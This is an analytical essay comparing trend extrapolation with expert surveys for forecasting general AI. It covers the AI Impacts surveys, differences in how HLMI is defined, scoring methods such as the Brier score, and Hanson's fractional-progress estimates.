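# Projecting measured AI trends versus surveying experts about general AI: which has forecast better

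## The claim and what a fair test of it needs

AI forecasting means predicting what AI systems will be able to do, and when. It has no established method. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes several methods that forecasters combine, all of them noisy, including trend extrapolation, comparisons with similar events, economic models, prediction markets and expert judgement.

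Trend extrapolation and expert surveys are often treated as rival methods. In trend extrapolation, a forecaster fits a curve to a domain trend, which is a series of measurements of AI performance in one field, and extends the curve. The measurements might be chess ratings or scores on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks. In an expert survey, AI researchers give dates or probabilities, and the usual summary is the median answer. The survey answers that attract the most attention are about general AI, meaning machines that match or beat people across the whole range of human work.

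The claim is that projecting measured progress in particular fields has produced better forecasts than asking experts when general AI will arrive. The economist Robin Hanson made an early argument of this kind in *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), where he asked researchers how far their own subfields had come and projected from their answers. The claim is appealing because anyone can check a projection against next year's measurement, whereas nobody has yet observed the general AI whose arrival the surveyed experts are trying to date.

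The claim draws on a distinction from psychology between the inside view, in which a forecaster reasons from the details of the case, and the outside view, in which the forecaster starts from how similar cases went. *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* (Grace, 2015) suggests the outside view as a remedy for people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take. Forecasters can also combine the two. Coefficient Giving's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* uses the outside view to set a starting probability, then adjusts it up or down based on inside-view considerations.

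### Method and target

The claim compares forecasts that differ in both method and target. It sets trend extrapolation about progress in one field against expert judgement about when general AI will arrive. If an extrapolated chess trend turns out right and a survey about general AI turns out wrong, the method may be the reason, or next year's chess rating may be easier to forecast than a machine without precedent. Either method can be applied to either target, which gives four combinations.

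| Method | Target | Example | Can anyone score it today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend extrapolation | One field | Continue the curve of how long a task AI systems can complete | Yes, once the forecast date has passed |
| Expert judgement | One field | Ask researchers when AI will write a top-forty hit | Yes, once the forecast date has passed |
| Trend extrapolation | General AI | Project computing power until it matches an estimate for the human brain | No |
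| Expert judgement | General AI | Ask researchers for the year when general AI becomes as likely as not | No, except that early dates can pass and fail |

The task-length curve comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It measures the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The brain comparison is the idea behind Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors model of 2020, one of the methods that Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) review in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. (Language models drafted most of that review, and its authors then checked and revised the text.)

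Some forecasts of general AI can already be checked. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) cites a 1973 survey in which British and American computer scientists split roughly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years for human-level computing. The first two periods have passed, but this shows only that those forecasts were too early. Until general AI exists, nobody can tell which of the remaining dates is close, or whether trend projections or expert surveys came closer.

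The methods also overlap more than they appear to in the table. Someone extrapolating a trend has to judge which data series to use, how many years to include, and what shape of curve to fit. A researcher answering a survey may well be thinking of a chart of such a trend.

### What the surveys mean by general AI

Survey questions about general AI usually refer to high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. Grace and colleagues, who surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023, defined it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to leave out aspects of a task where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. Respondents were also to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, so HLMI could arrive while most people still had their jobs. Finally, they were to assume that science continues without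 major disruption, so a war that halted research would void the forecast without proving it wrong.

Other surveys used the same abbreviation for easier targets. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, asked about a machine that could practise most professions at least as well as an ordinary person. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) deliberately raised the threshold from most professions to all tasks and added the condition about cost. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which the H stood for "human-level" and the threshold was doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Machines could pass that threshold years before they could do every task. Different median dates from two surveys therefore can't be called a contradiction without comparing the wording of the questions.

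### Same question, same date, same information

In 2015, Grace sensibly proposed comparing the different ways of asking by using them on similar predictions that can be checked sooner. Such an experiment can test the method only if everything else is equal.

A fair test compares forecasts of the same event, but survey respondents can interpret the same question differently. *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), from AI Impacts, the research project led by Katja Grace that runs the largest series of these surveys, gives the example of two researchers answering about human-level AI. One had in mind a machine that processes information on roughly the same principles as people do, and the other a machine able to do about 80% of human jobs. People also use the word "predict" differently. Some mean the year when the event becomes more likely than not, and others mean the year when it is almost certain.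 Trend projections can also be mismatched with the survey question. Extending a curve of scores on a mathematics test gives a forecast about that test, which can't be fairly compared with survey answers about when AI will replace mathematicians.

The starting date matters because the near future is easier to predict. A trend fitted in 2021 and checked in 2022 has one year in which to go wrong, while a 2016 survey answer about 2022 has six. An analyst can also backtest trend extrapolation by fitting it to earlier data and scoring it on later data, but can't go back and survey the researchers of 2005. Because the analyst in a backtest already knows what happened, they may unintentionally pick a series that stayed smooth.

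Forecasts made in the same spring can still draw on different information. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*) asked experts, members of the public and superforecasters (generalists with proven accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments) to predict the longest 80% time horizon that any AI system would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart. Someone answering on May 9 could use this measurement, which did not exist on April 21, and any curve fitted in June would include it. Scoring the June curve against the April answers would give the curve an unfair advantage because it used later data.

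Survey respondents can give probabilities, while a fitted curve gives one value per date unless its maker also states how far off it might be. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of year and probability, then fitted a smooth distribution to them that gives a probability for any year. A trend forecast needs an equivalent distribution before both methods can be scored the same way.

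### Why success in one field may not carry over

Even if trend extrapolation had beaten expert surveys on every question about a single field, that would not show that it can predict when general AI will arrive. It would be a good reason to use extrapolation for single-field questions, and some reason to take it seriously elsewhere.

When forecasting chess ratings, the forecaster measures the thing to be forecast. For general AI, someone must first decide what value on what measure would count as general AI, which can't be read off a trend line. Sarma and colleagues point out that the step from brain-equivalent computing power to general AI is an assumption nobody has demonstrated. A forecaster could predict the growth of computing power exactly and still be wrong by decades about when general AI arrives. Long data series also exist only where somebody has found a way to measure progress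 numerically, as with games and examinations, and a good deal of human work has never had such a measure.

The time span differs too. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, graded researchers' forecasts about single tasks after about six years. He warns that accuracy over such a period may not predict accuracy on longer-term questions, and had found no evidence either way. Researchers' record on narrow milestones, good or bad, may therefore not show how well they forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

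### Scoring a forecast

Resolution is the settling of a forecasting question once its outcome is known, and the question's wording can make it difficult. The 2016 survey asked when each task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Outsiders cannot observe that, so Levermore counted only what laboratories had publicly achieved. This probably undercounts the feasible tasks, and he describes his verdicts as somewhat subjective.

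A question about general AI can be resolved only if it uses something checkable as a stand-in for general AI. The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 study that the Forecasting Research Institute describes in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. That question will have a clear answer, but the answer will only establish whether Bostrom has said so.

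A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen, and likewise for other probabilities. If they forecast the dates by which events have a 50% chance of happening, those dates should turn out too early about as often as too late, as Asterisk magazine's *Through a Glass Darkly* puts it. Checking calibration takes many questions, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 50% to each of ten independent events will see fewer than three or more than seven of them happen about one time in nine. AI milestones are also rarely independent, since one advance in language models can bring several forward.

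The Brier score puts calibration and boldness into a single number. It is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to an event that happens, 30% to one that does not, and 10% to one that does. The squared gaps between forecast and outcome are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.81, and their average is 0.31. For comparison, Levermore gives scores of 0 for complete confidence that is always right, 0.25 for answering 50% every time, and 0.33 for picking probabilities at random. This forecaster leaned the right way on two questions out of three but still scored worse than someone who answered 50% every time, because the 10% forecast was confident and wrong.

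By the same arithmetic, scoring a general-AI forecast can reveal little for now. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave HLMI an aggregate 10% chance of arriving by 2027. If it doesn't arrive by then, that forecast will score 0.01, and a sceptic's forecast of 1% will score 0.0001. Both scores look excellent, and the difference between them is almost no evidence of who understands the matter better. For a related reason, Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable, since everyone tends to score well on a set full of events that were never likely to happen.

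For quantities, the simplest measure is percentage error, the gap between forecast and outcome divided by the outcome. A forecast of 4 hours for a time horizon that turns out to be 5 hours has an error of 20%. When a quantity grows by doubling, this measure gives overestimates a larger error than equivalent underestimates. A forecast of twice the true value is 100% off and a forecast of half the true value is 50% off, although each missed by one doubling. Percentage error can also understate a large mistake near the top of a scale. A forecast of 90% for a benchmark score that turns out to be 95% is only about 5% off, but it implies twice as many wrong answers as the system gave.

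### Two baselines

A score means little without something to compare it with. The tutorial *Simple forecasting techniques* recommends starting with the crudest methods available and considering a complex one only if it beats them.

The no-change rule forecasts that today's value will persist. The trend rule continues the recent average rate of change without any judgement:

forecast = last value + h × (last value − first value) / (number of periods between them)

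Here h is the number of periods ahead. If a benchmark score went from 40 to 46 to 60 in yearly steps, the average gain is 10 points a year. For two years ahead, the no-change rule gives 60 and the trend rule gives 80. For five years ahead, the trend rule gives 110, which is impossible on a test marked out of 100. For quantities that grow by multiplying, the usual version of the trend rule continues the average growth factor. A time horizon that went from 10 to 20 to 40 minutes would then reach 80 minutes at the next step, whereas a straight line would give 55. Whoever runs the test has to choose between these versions before seeing the outcome, because otherwise their judgement could again influence the forecast.

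The no-change rule is easier to beat on quantities that double every year than on ones that barely move, so its strength as a benchmark depends on the mix of questions. The trend rule matters more for the claim because it is a form of trend extrapolation that needs almost no skill. Scoring people against it on the same questions is close to a direct test of the claim for single fields. The Forecasting Research Institute ran such a test on the 38 of 172 tournament questions that had resolved.

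## How surveys about general AI work and how their answers have held up

The longest-running surveys about general AI come from AI Impacts, which asked AI researchers nearly identical questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. The report on the December 2024 survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, about 21 months after the researchers answered.

### Who answers

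For its surveys, AI Impacts writes to everyone who published at certain leading AI research venues in the previous year and whose address it can find. In 2016 and 2022 it covered two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. Since 2023 it has covered six venues.

The organisers try to reach people who have no strong views on the subject. According to AI Impacts' methods *FAQ*, the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". The team announced the survey in advance, sent many reminders and paid respondents about $50 each. It had also tested the questions by asking people to say aloud what they thought each one meant.

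Most researchers invited to take these surveys don't reply. The response rate was 21% in 2016, 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. For the latest survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, or 10%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. It analysed 1,580 replies after removing people it had invited by mistake. Low response rates are normal for mailings of this size, and they bias the results only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't.

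AI Impacts checked for non-response bias in 2023 by looking up details of people who had not replied. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee. They also expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than everyone else, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date. Other biases could work in the opposite direction. Sarma and colleagues note that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field. Researchers at the leading AI companies, who see new systems first, are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list.

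### How the answers become one date

Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities, in one of two formats. AI Impacts randomly assigns half of them to fixed-probability questions, which ask how many years it will take for the chance that the milestone has happened to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The rest get fixed-year questions, which ask for the chance that the milestone will happen within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years.

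The smooth distribution that the analysts fit to each person's answers is a gamma distribution, a flexible curve, often used for waiting times, that starts at zero and climbs towards 100%. To combine the respondents, they average the heights of all the curves at every date:

P(t) = (1/N) × Σ Fᵢ(t)

Here Fᵢ(t) is the probability, on respondent i's curve, that the milestone happens within t years, and N is the number of respondents. The published "median" is the date at which the averaged curve, P(t), reaches 50%, which can differ from the middle respondent's answer. Suppose three people give HLMI a 60%, 50% and 4% chance of arriving within 20 years. The middle respondent's 50% date is 20 years away, but the average probability at that point is 38%, so the published date would be later.

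Something similar may have happened in 2016. The supplement to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports a median answer of 100 years, or 2116, for an even chance of "full automation of labor". The combined curve reached an even chance in 2136.

Fitting curves also adds information that respondents did not give. Someone who gives a milestone a 5%, 10% and 30% chance after 10, 20 and 50 years has not said when the chance reaches 50%. The fitted curve supplies a date, which depends largely on the curve's shape. The curve also rules out the answer "never", since every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the surveys in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and pointed out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls.

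The two question formats produce very different forecasts. In 2023, respondents given fixed-probability questions put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, at about 2040, while those given fixed-year questions put it 34 years away, at about 2057. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they give both equal weight.

### The four HLMI dates

All four surveys used the same definition of HLMI, which covers every task. AI Impacts asked other respondents about the full automation of labour, the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

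| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of HLMI | Years ahead | Even chance of full automation | Gap between the two dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 56 years |

(Some accounts give 2059 for the 2022 survey. AI Impacts first published that figure, and later changes to its code and data cleaning moved the date by a year.)

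The forecast date for HLMI hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in that interval. The wider range of venues in 2023 doesn't seem to explain the change, because respondents from the four new venues had similar opinions to those from the original two. Sampling noise is also an unlikely explanation, because Grace and colleagues found a difference among respondents with fixed-probability questions that would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0001).

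Researchers did change their minds, and a revision that large counts against the 2022 forecast. New evidence should change a good forecast, but a shift of 13 years in about 15 months means either that the intervening events were extraordinarily surprising or that many respondents in 2022 hadn't thought much about recent progress. Their forecasts for individual tasks changed much less. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, the even-odds date moved an average of one year earlier, and for 11 of them it moved later. If respondents had based the HLMI date on their forecasts for individual tasks, the two would probably have moved more nearly together.

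Individual answers also varied widely, which the averages don't show. Respondents seem partly aware of this. When AI Impacts asked 671 of them in 2023 how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 44% answered "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot".

### Tasks and occupations

The gap between the forecasts for HLMI and for full automation is the most serious inconsistency in the surveys. An occupation is either a complex task or a collection of tasks, so once machines have reached HLMI, they should also be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. Full automation should then be about as likely as HLMI by any given year. In 2023, however, respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, but gave full automation a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance only by 2116.

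The survey randomly assigned respondents to the two questions. 1,714 people answered the one about HLMI and 774 answered the one about full automation, so differences between the two groups can't easily explain the 69-year gap in their answers. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Impacts Survey* focuses on the inconsistencies, under the heading "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions".

Grace and colleagues call the result surprising and say they don't know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities in their preprint. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, so people answering about occupations may have allowed for wars or other interruptions. Respondents may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Some may have estimated when employers would actually replace workers, even though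 the instructions were to consider only feasibility.

The order of the questions may matter too. Before estimating when all jobs could be automated, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last that machines could take over. The most common category was computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences and healthcare. Thinking first about the hardest job to automate could easily push back the date for all jobs, and people answering the HLMI question weren't prompted to do this.

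None of these explanations makes both dates reliable forecasts of the same thing. If respondents understood the questions as intended, at least one of the dates is wrong by decades. If they didn't, readers can't be sure what either group was forecasting. Either way, the wording changed the answer about five times as much as the year of AI progress before the 2023 survey did. Quoting the HLMI date without the full-automation date therefore makes researchers' opinion look much more settled than it is. Adamczewski pooled the answers to the two questions and got a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. That 55-year range probably summarizes what researchers believed in 2023 better than either median.

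Comparing answers to the same question over time avoids part of this problem, because the wording should distort each survey's results in a similar way. The forecast dates for HLMI and full automation have both moved earlier since 2022. Between 2016 and 2022, however, the HLMI date moved one year earlier while the full-automation date moved 28 years later, so it was unclear at that point whether researchers had become more or less optimistic.

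Katja Grace writes in the FAQ about the surveys that "there seems little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable" and recommends treating them as rough estimates. She argues that the surveys are still useful because policymakers have to act on some guess about the future, and the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than one person's unstated assumptions.

### The same people three years later

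Each new survey draws on a largely different group of people, so it is hard to tell how stable any one researcher's view is. *Forecasting AI Progress*, the 2022 paper by Zhang and colleagues on their 2019 survey, partly addresses this by comparing the answers of 49 respondents with those they gave in 2016. The group's combined date for an even chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076.

The change wasn't statistically significant. With only 49 people in the matched group, a few large revisions can move the average by more than a decade, so the result doesn't establish that researchers had become more pessimistic. A survey this small could miss a real change of ten years or show one that hadn't happened. The researchers whom Zhang and colleagues contacted for the first time in 2019 held views similar to those of the 2016 respondents, which suggests that opinion across the field was fairly steady.

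### Milestones that have come due

AI Impacts also asked researchers in 2016 about 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, transcribing speech, writing a high-school history essay and winning the World Series of Poker. Some of the forecast dates have passed, and these answers are the best evidence in favour of expert surveys.

Levermore went through the tasks in early 2023. He judged that the researchers had expected 9 of them to have happened by then, and that 10 had. A forecaster can get the total right and the individual tasks wrong, so he also calculated a Brier score. The researchers' score was 0.21, somewhat better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

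He then checked whether their forecasts were generally too early or too late. Their score would have worsened to 0.26 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and to 0.29 if they had expected every task sooner by the same factor. This is evidence against a large bias in either direction over this period.

This is a respectable result. The researchers gave their forecasts in 2016, a year before the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, so hindsight couldn't have influenced them the way it can influence a backtest. The tasks were also varied, and several had no series of measurements to extrapolate. Trend extrapolation is little help in predicting when a machine will write a bestselling novel, but a researcher can at least make an informed guess.

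Levermore's caveats about public achievements, subjective verdicts and the short time span limit how much we can conclude from the result. He also used the probabilities the researchers gave for particular years instead of fitting a full curve for each task, and he often had to round down, which probably made their forecasts look more conservative and less accurate than they were. There are also only 32 tasks, and they are far from independent, so a lead of 0.04 over always answering 50% could be luck.

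The blogger Scott Alexander examined the same record in his Asterisk article *Through a Glass Darkly*. He also thought the 2016 respondents had done well overall, but the 2022 answers made him doubt how much skill was involved. Researchers in 2022 expected some tasks to take several more years, although AI systems had arguably done them already or would do so within months. If the 2016 respondents had succeeded because they understood the pace of progress, the 2022 respondents should have done at least as well, because they had more information and were predicting events that were closer.

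The way AI Impacts runs the survey may explain part of this. It keeps every task from 2016, whether or not its team thinks AI has achieved it, and each respondent answers about only four tasks. A robotics specialist may have to predict when AI will reach a translation milestone without knowing the latest results. People may also assume that a task wouldn't be on the list if a machine could already do it. The task descriptions are strict, so a system that seems to do a task may not meet the exact wording. Even so, the 2022 answers weaken the case for treating the 2016 score as a stable measure of researchers' skill. Researchers in the later surveys gave later dates than those in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared.

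The 2016 survey also asked researchers how far their own subfields had come, which gives another way to derive a date from expert judgement.

### Older predictions

Before these surveys, much of the argument about experts relied on collections of public statements. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction. The two also concluded that experts' predictions looked the same as non-experts', and sceptics often cited this as evidence that AI researchers have no special insight into the question.

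Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a mistake. In 2016, Katja Grace pointed out that the published data didn't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, so an expert who reasoned from a model of computing power would have counted as a non-expert. They agreed this was an error. Their tally of 15-to-25-year predictions doesn't depend on that column, but their paper no longer supports the claim that experts do no better than the public.

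Public statements are a poor substitute for a survey because people who volunteer a date for human-level AI tend to be those who find the subject exciting or are promoting a book. AI Impacts clearly improves on this by writing to every author at a venue.

### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the same group of people, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In spring 2026 it asked them when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, defining AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

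Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the experts gave a median chance of 80%. An even chance by 2050 on this assumption is roughly a 40% chance without it (0.5 × 0.8), so the unconditional even-odds date would be later than 2050. AI Impacts' latest survey gives an HLMI date of 2042 without this condition, so comparing it directly with 2050 understates the disagreement. The targets also differ. LEAP's definition leaves out physical work, which should make AGI easier to reach, but requires machines to beat very good professionals.

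Question wording has caused problems for this panel too. For an earlier report, the institute described several scenarios for AI in 2030, including one of "rapid" progress, and asked panelists what share of the panel would eventually judge each one closest to reality. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute first reported as though experts gave rapid progress a 23% chance.

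Critics objected, among them a blogger who writes as titotal. Expecting 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario is different from giving rapid progress a 23% chance. One panelist could answer 23% because they give rapid progress a 23% chance and think everyone will choose the rapid scenario if it happens and nobody will if it doesn't. Another could give rapid progress no chance, because they are certain that progress will be moderate, and still answer 23% because they expect that share of their colleagues to describe it as rapid.

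The institute accepted the point and rewrote the passage in its report and the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum. According to the new text, quoted in a comment under *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The 80% figure for AGI also depends on panelists' future answers, since it is the chance that most of them will agree before 2100 that AGI exists.

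## Projecting experts' estimates of progress in their own subfields

Researchers can contribute to a forecast of general AI without naming a date, by estimating how far their own subfields have come. In 2012 Hanson, who had worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, presented a paper at a conference on probabilistic methods in AI. He guessed that in twenty years the areas he knew best had covered 5–10% of the distance from their starting point to human-level ability, with no noticeable acceleration. A few other people there with twenty years in the field roughly agreed.

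An estimate of this kind is called fractional progress. If a subfield has covered a fraction f of the distance in T years and continues at the same average rate, then:

years remaining = T / f − T

If a subfield covers 5% of the distance in 20 years, the whole distance takes 400 years, of which 380 remain. At 10%, it takes 200 years, of which 180 remain. Hanson concluded that probably at least a century remained, and maybe many centuries.

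The projection is very sensitive to changes in an expert's estimate when that estimate is small. Answering 4% instead of 5% adds 100 years, while answering 49% instead of 50% adds less than one. People estimating from memory tend to give round numbers, so the 200-year difference between the 5% and 10% projections may be mostly due to rounding.

### Why ask about the past

As Sarma and colleagues point out, experts can't have a track record in predicting general AI. But experts know the history of their own subfields, and Hanson thinks this makes their estimates of past progress more trustworthy than the dates they predict for general AI.

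In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson explained this using construal-level theory, a psychological account of how people think about abstract, distant things and about concrete, close ones. When people think about AI in general, he said, they rely on simple theories and neglect messy details. A researcher who has spent twenty years on difficult problems in one area remembers the obstacles that remain. Hanson gave the example of people in the 1960s who thought a machine that could play chess could do anything, because they didn't appreciate how many other kinds of task there were. An experienced researcher who saw AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, could list the simplifying assumptions that made Go easier than most problems.

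He added that past experience is relevant only if the field keeps working on similar problems with similar tools, people and incentives. The condition is reasonable, but it weakens the argument considerably, because a researcher can't tell from twenty years of memories whether a new tool is about to change the field.

Hanson also asked people to judge their field as researchers had conceived it twenty years earlier. Otherwise they could define the field in hindsight around whatever had succeeded, which would exaggerate progress. The rule should also keep them from leaving out problems that stopped counting as AI once they were solved.

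### The answers Hanson collected

Between 2012 and 2017, Hanson put his question to researchers he met at conferences, workshops and private events. The table lists the answers, most of which also appear in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*. The last column gives the result of the formula above, counted from the year of each answer.

| Year | Researcher | Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Years remaining at a constant rate |
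|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Several conference attendees | Probability-related areas | 5–10% | None | 180–380 |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None | 380 |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None | 180 |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Not given | Over 1,980 |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | Not given | 80 |
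| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | Not given | 0 |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster | Over 1,980 |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early human vision | 5% | Slower | 380 |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower | 180 |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | Not given | 380 |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster in the last 2–3 years | 380 |
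| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | Not given | 0 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in the last 5 years | 180 |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster in the last 5 years | 380 |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | Not given | Over 3,980 |

The sample is small and limited to people Hanson happened to meet, one of whom, Meese, studies human vision. Three of the four respondents who reported acceleration placed it within the previous five years, and a twenty-year average hides such a recent change.

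### Grace's explanations for the gap

In surveys at the time, experts asked directly for a date put it thirty or forty years away, while the answers Hanson collected implied centuries. In January 2015 Grace listed possible reasons for the difference.

Hanson's small sample may have included unusually slow subfields or researchers who are hard to impress. He asked the question in conversation and had a view of his own, so he may have led people to answer modestly or agree with him. The people willing to estimate progress in their own subfields may also differ from those willing to forecast general AI.

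Grace also considered problems with the questions. Asking for a date may prompt the overoptimism that people show about their own projects, which is close to Hanson's explanation. Either question might also be too hard for the answers to be meaningful.

Both sets of answers may also be sensible. Researchers may expect a few fast-moving subfields to produce general AI without contributions from the rest, or have reasons to expect progress to accelerate even though it hasn't so far. They may also use the word "acceleration" differently from Hanson. If the fraction covered grows by the same percentage every year, some people would call that steady progress, even though each year adds more than the one before.

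Which dates to believe depends on why the two methods disagree. The projections of centuries deserve more weight if people are overoptimistic when asked for a date, while the direct estimates of decades deserve more if people have good reasons to expect acceleration. Grace suggested finding out whether the gap came from the different questions or from Hanson's survey being small and casual.

### The larger test in 2016

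AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* included a version of Hanson's question that replaced his twenty years with the time each respondent had worked in their area. Machine learning researchers named the area they had worked in longest and said how long they had been in it. They then estimated how far the area had progressed since they started, as a share of the distance from its level at that time to "roughly human level abilities" at its tasks.

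AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied the formula to these answers and to Hanson's, and counted the remaining years from 2020.

| Respondents | Number | Median years remaining from 2020 | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's sample | About 15 | 372 | 2392 |
| All 2016 respondents | 107 | 36 | 2056 |
| At least 20 years in the field | 8 | 142 | 2162 |
| At least 10 years in the field | 38 | 86 | 2106 |
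| Under 10 years in the field | 69 | 24 | 2044 |

(The 372 years are what a 5% answer given in 2012 implies: 400 years, less the 20 already past and the 8 between 2012 and 2020.)

The overall result of 36 years points to 2056, the same year as one of the survey's direct answers. Respondents who were asked when HLMI would have an even chance of existing gave a median of 40 years from 2016. This match weakens the idea that asking about past progress by itself produces much longer forecasts. Most of the gap disappeared when a larger group answered the question in a questionnaire.

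The exact match is probably a coincidence. Other respondents to the same survey, asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years, gave a median of only 30%. The two dates also describe different events. HLMI requires machines to do every task, whereas 2056 is when the median subfield would reach human level, with about half the subfields still short of it. If progress continued at a constant rate, HLMI should come after 2056.

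Hanson suggested in 2020 that the 2016 survey gave shorter times than his own because he had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. When AI Impacts counted only the 2016 respondents with that much experience, the median rose to 142 years. This group had only eight people, so one or two different answers could change the result substantially, but the 38 people with at least ten years' experience also gave a much longer time than the newcomers did.

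AI Impacts offers two explanations. Newcomers may overrate the progress they have seen, or most of the progress may have been recent. If it was recent, the two groups could agree about what happened and still produce different forecasts. Suppose a subfield covered 5% of the distance between 1996 and 2011 and another 15% by 2016. Someone who started in 1996 would report 20% in twenty years, and at that rate the rest would take 80 years. Someone who started in 2011 would report that about 16% of the distance remaining when they started was covered in five years, and at that rate the rest would take about 27 years.

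The date the formula gives therefore depends on how far back people look. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers in 2023 about the pace of progress in their areas, the median respondent had worked in theirs for five years. A projection from such a group would rely heavily on the pace of progress during the latest boom.

### What the formula assumes

The assumption of a constant rate conflicts with what most respondents reported. The results table in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* shows that 65% said progress had been faster in the second half of their career, 24% said it had been about equal, and 11% said it had been faster in the first half. The formula leaves out those answers, which could change its projections greatly. If a subfield covered 5% of the distance to human level in twenty years and then doubled its pace every twenty years, it would reach human level about 66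 years later, instead of the 380 years projected at a constant rate.

Researchers also thought that progress depended on inputs such as cheaper hardware. AI Impacts told respondents that computing hardware had become 20 times cheaper over the previous ten years, and asked how much less progress there would have been if it had become only 5 times cheaper. The median answer was 50% less. If that is roughly right, the rate of progress depends on how quickly computing power and other inputs grow, so a large increase in spending could make twenty years of experience a poor guide to future progress.

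The formula also needs a scale on which 10% of the distance means the same amount of progress at the beginning as at the end, and nobody has defined one. In 2014 Peter Norvig told Hanson that speech recognition and machine translation had gone "from not usable to usable" in twenty years, while deeper question answering still had far to go. AI Impacts found this answer hard to fit into the survey's framework. Becoming usable is a large practical change, but it doesn't correspond to any particular percentage.

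The choice of scale can greatly change the projection. One dollar growing at 10% a year becomes $100 after about 48 years, which is a tenth of the way to $1,000 when measured in dollars. The formula would predict more than 400 further years, but the remaining growth takes about 24. Measuring the distance in doublings would give the right answer. Researchers judging their subfields may be thinking of either kind of scale, and the survey didn't specify one.

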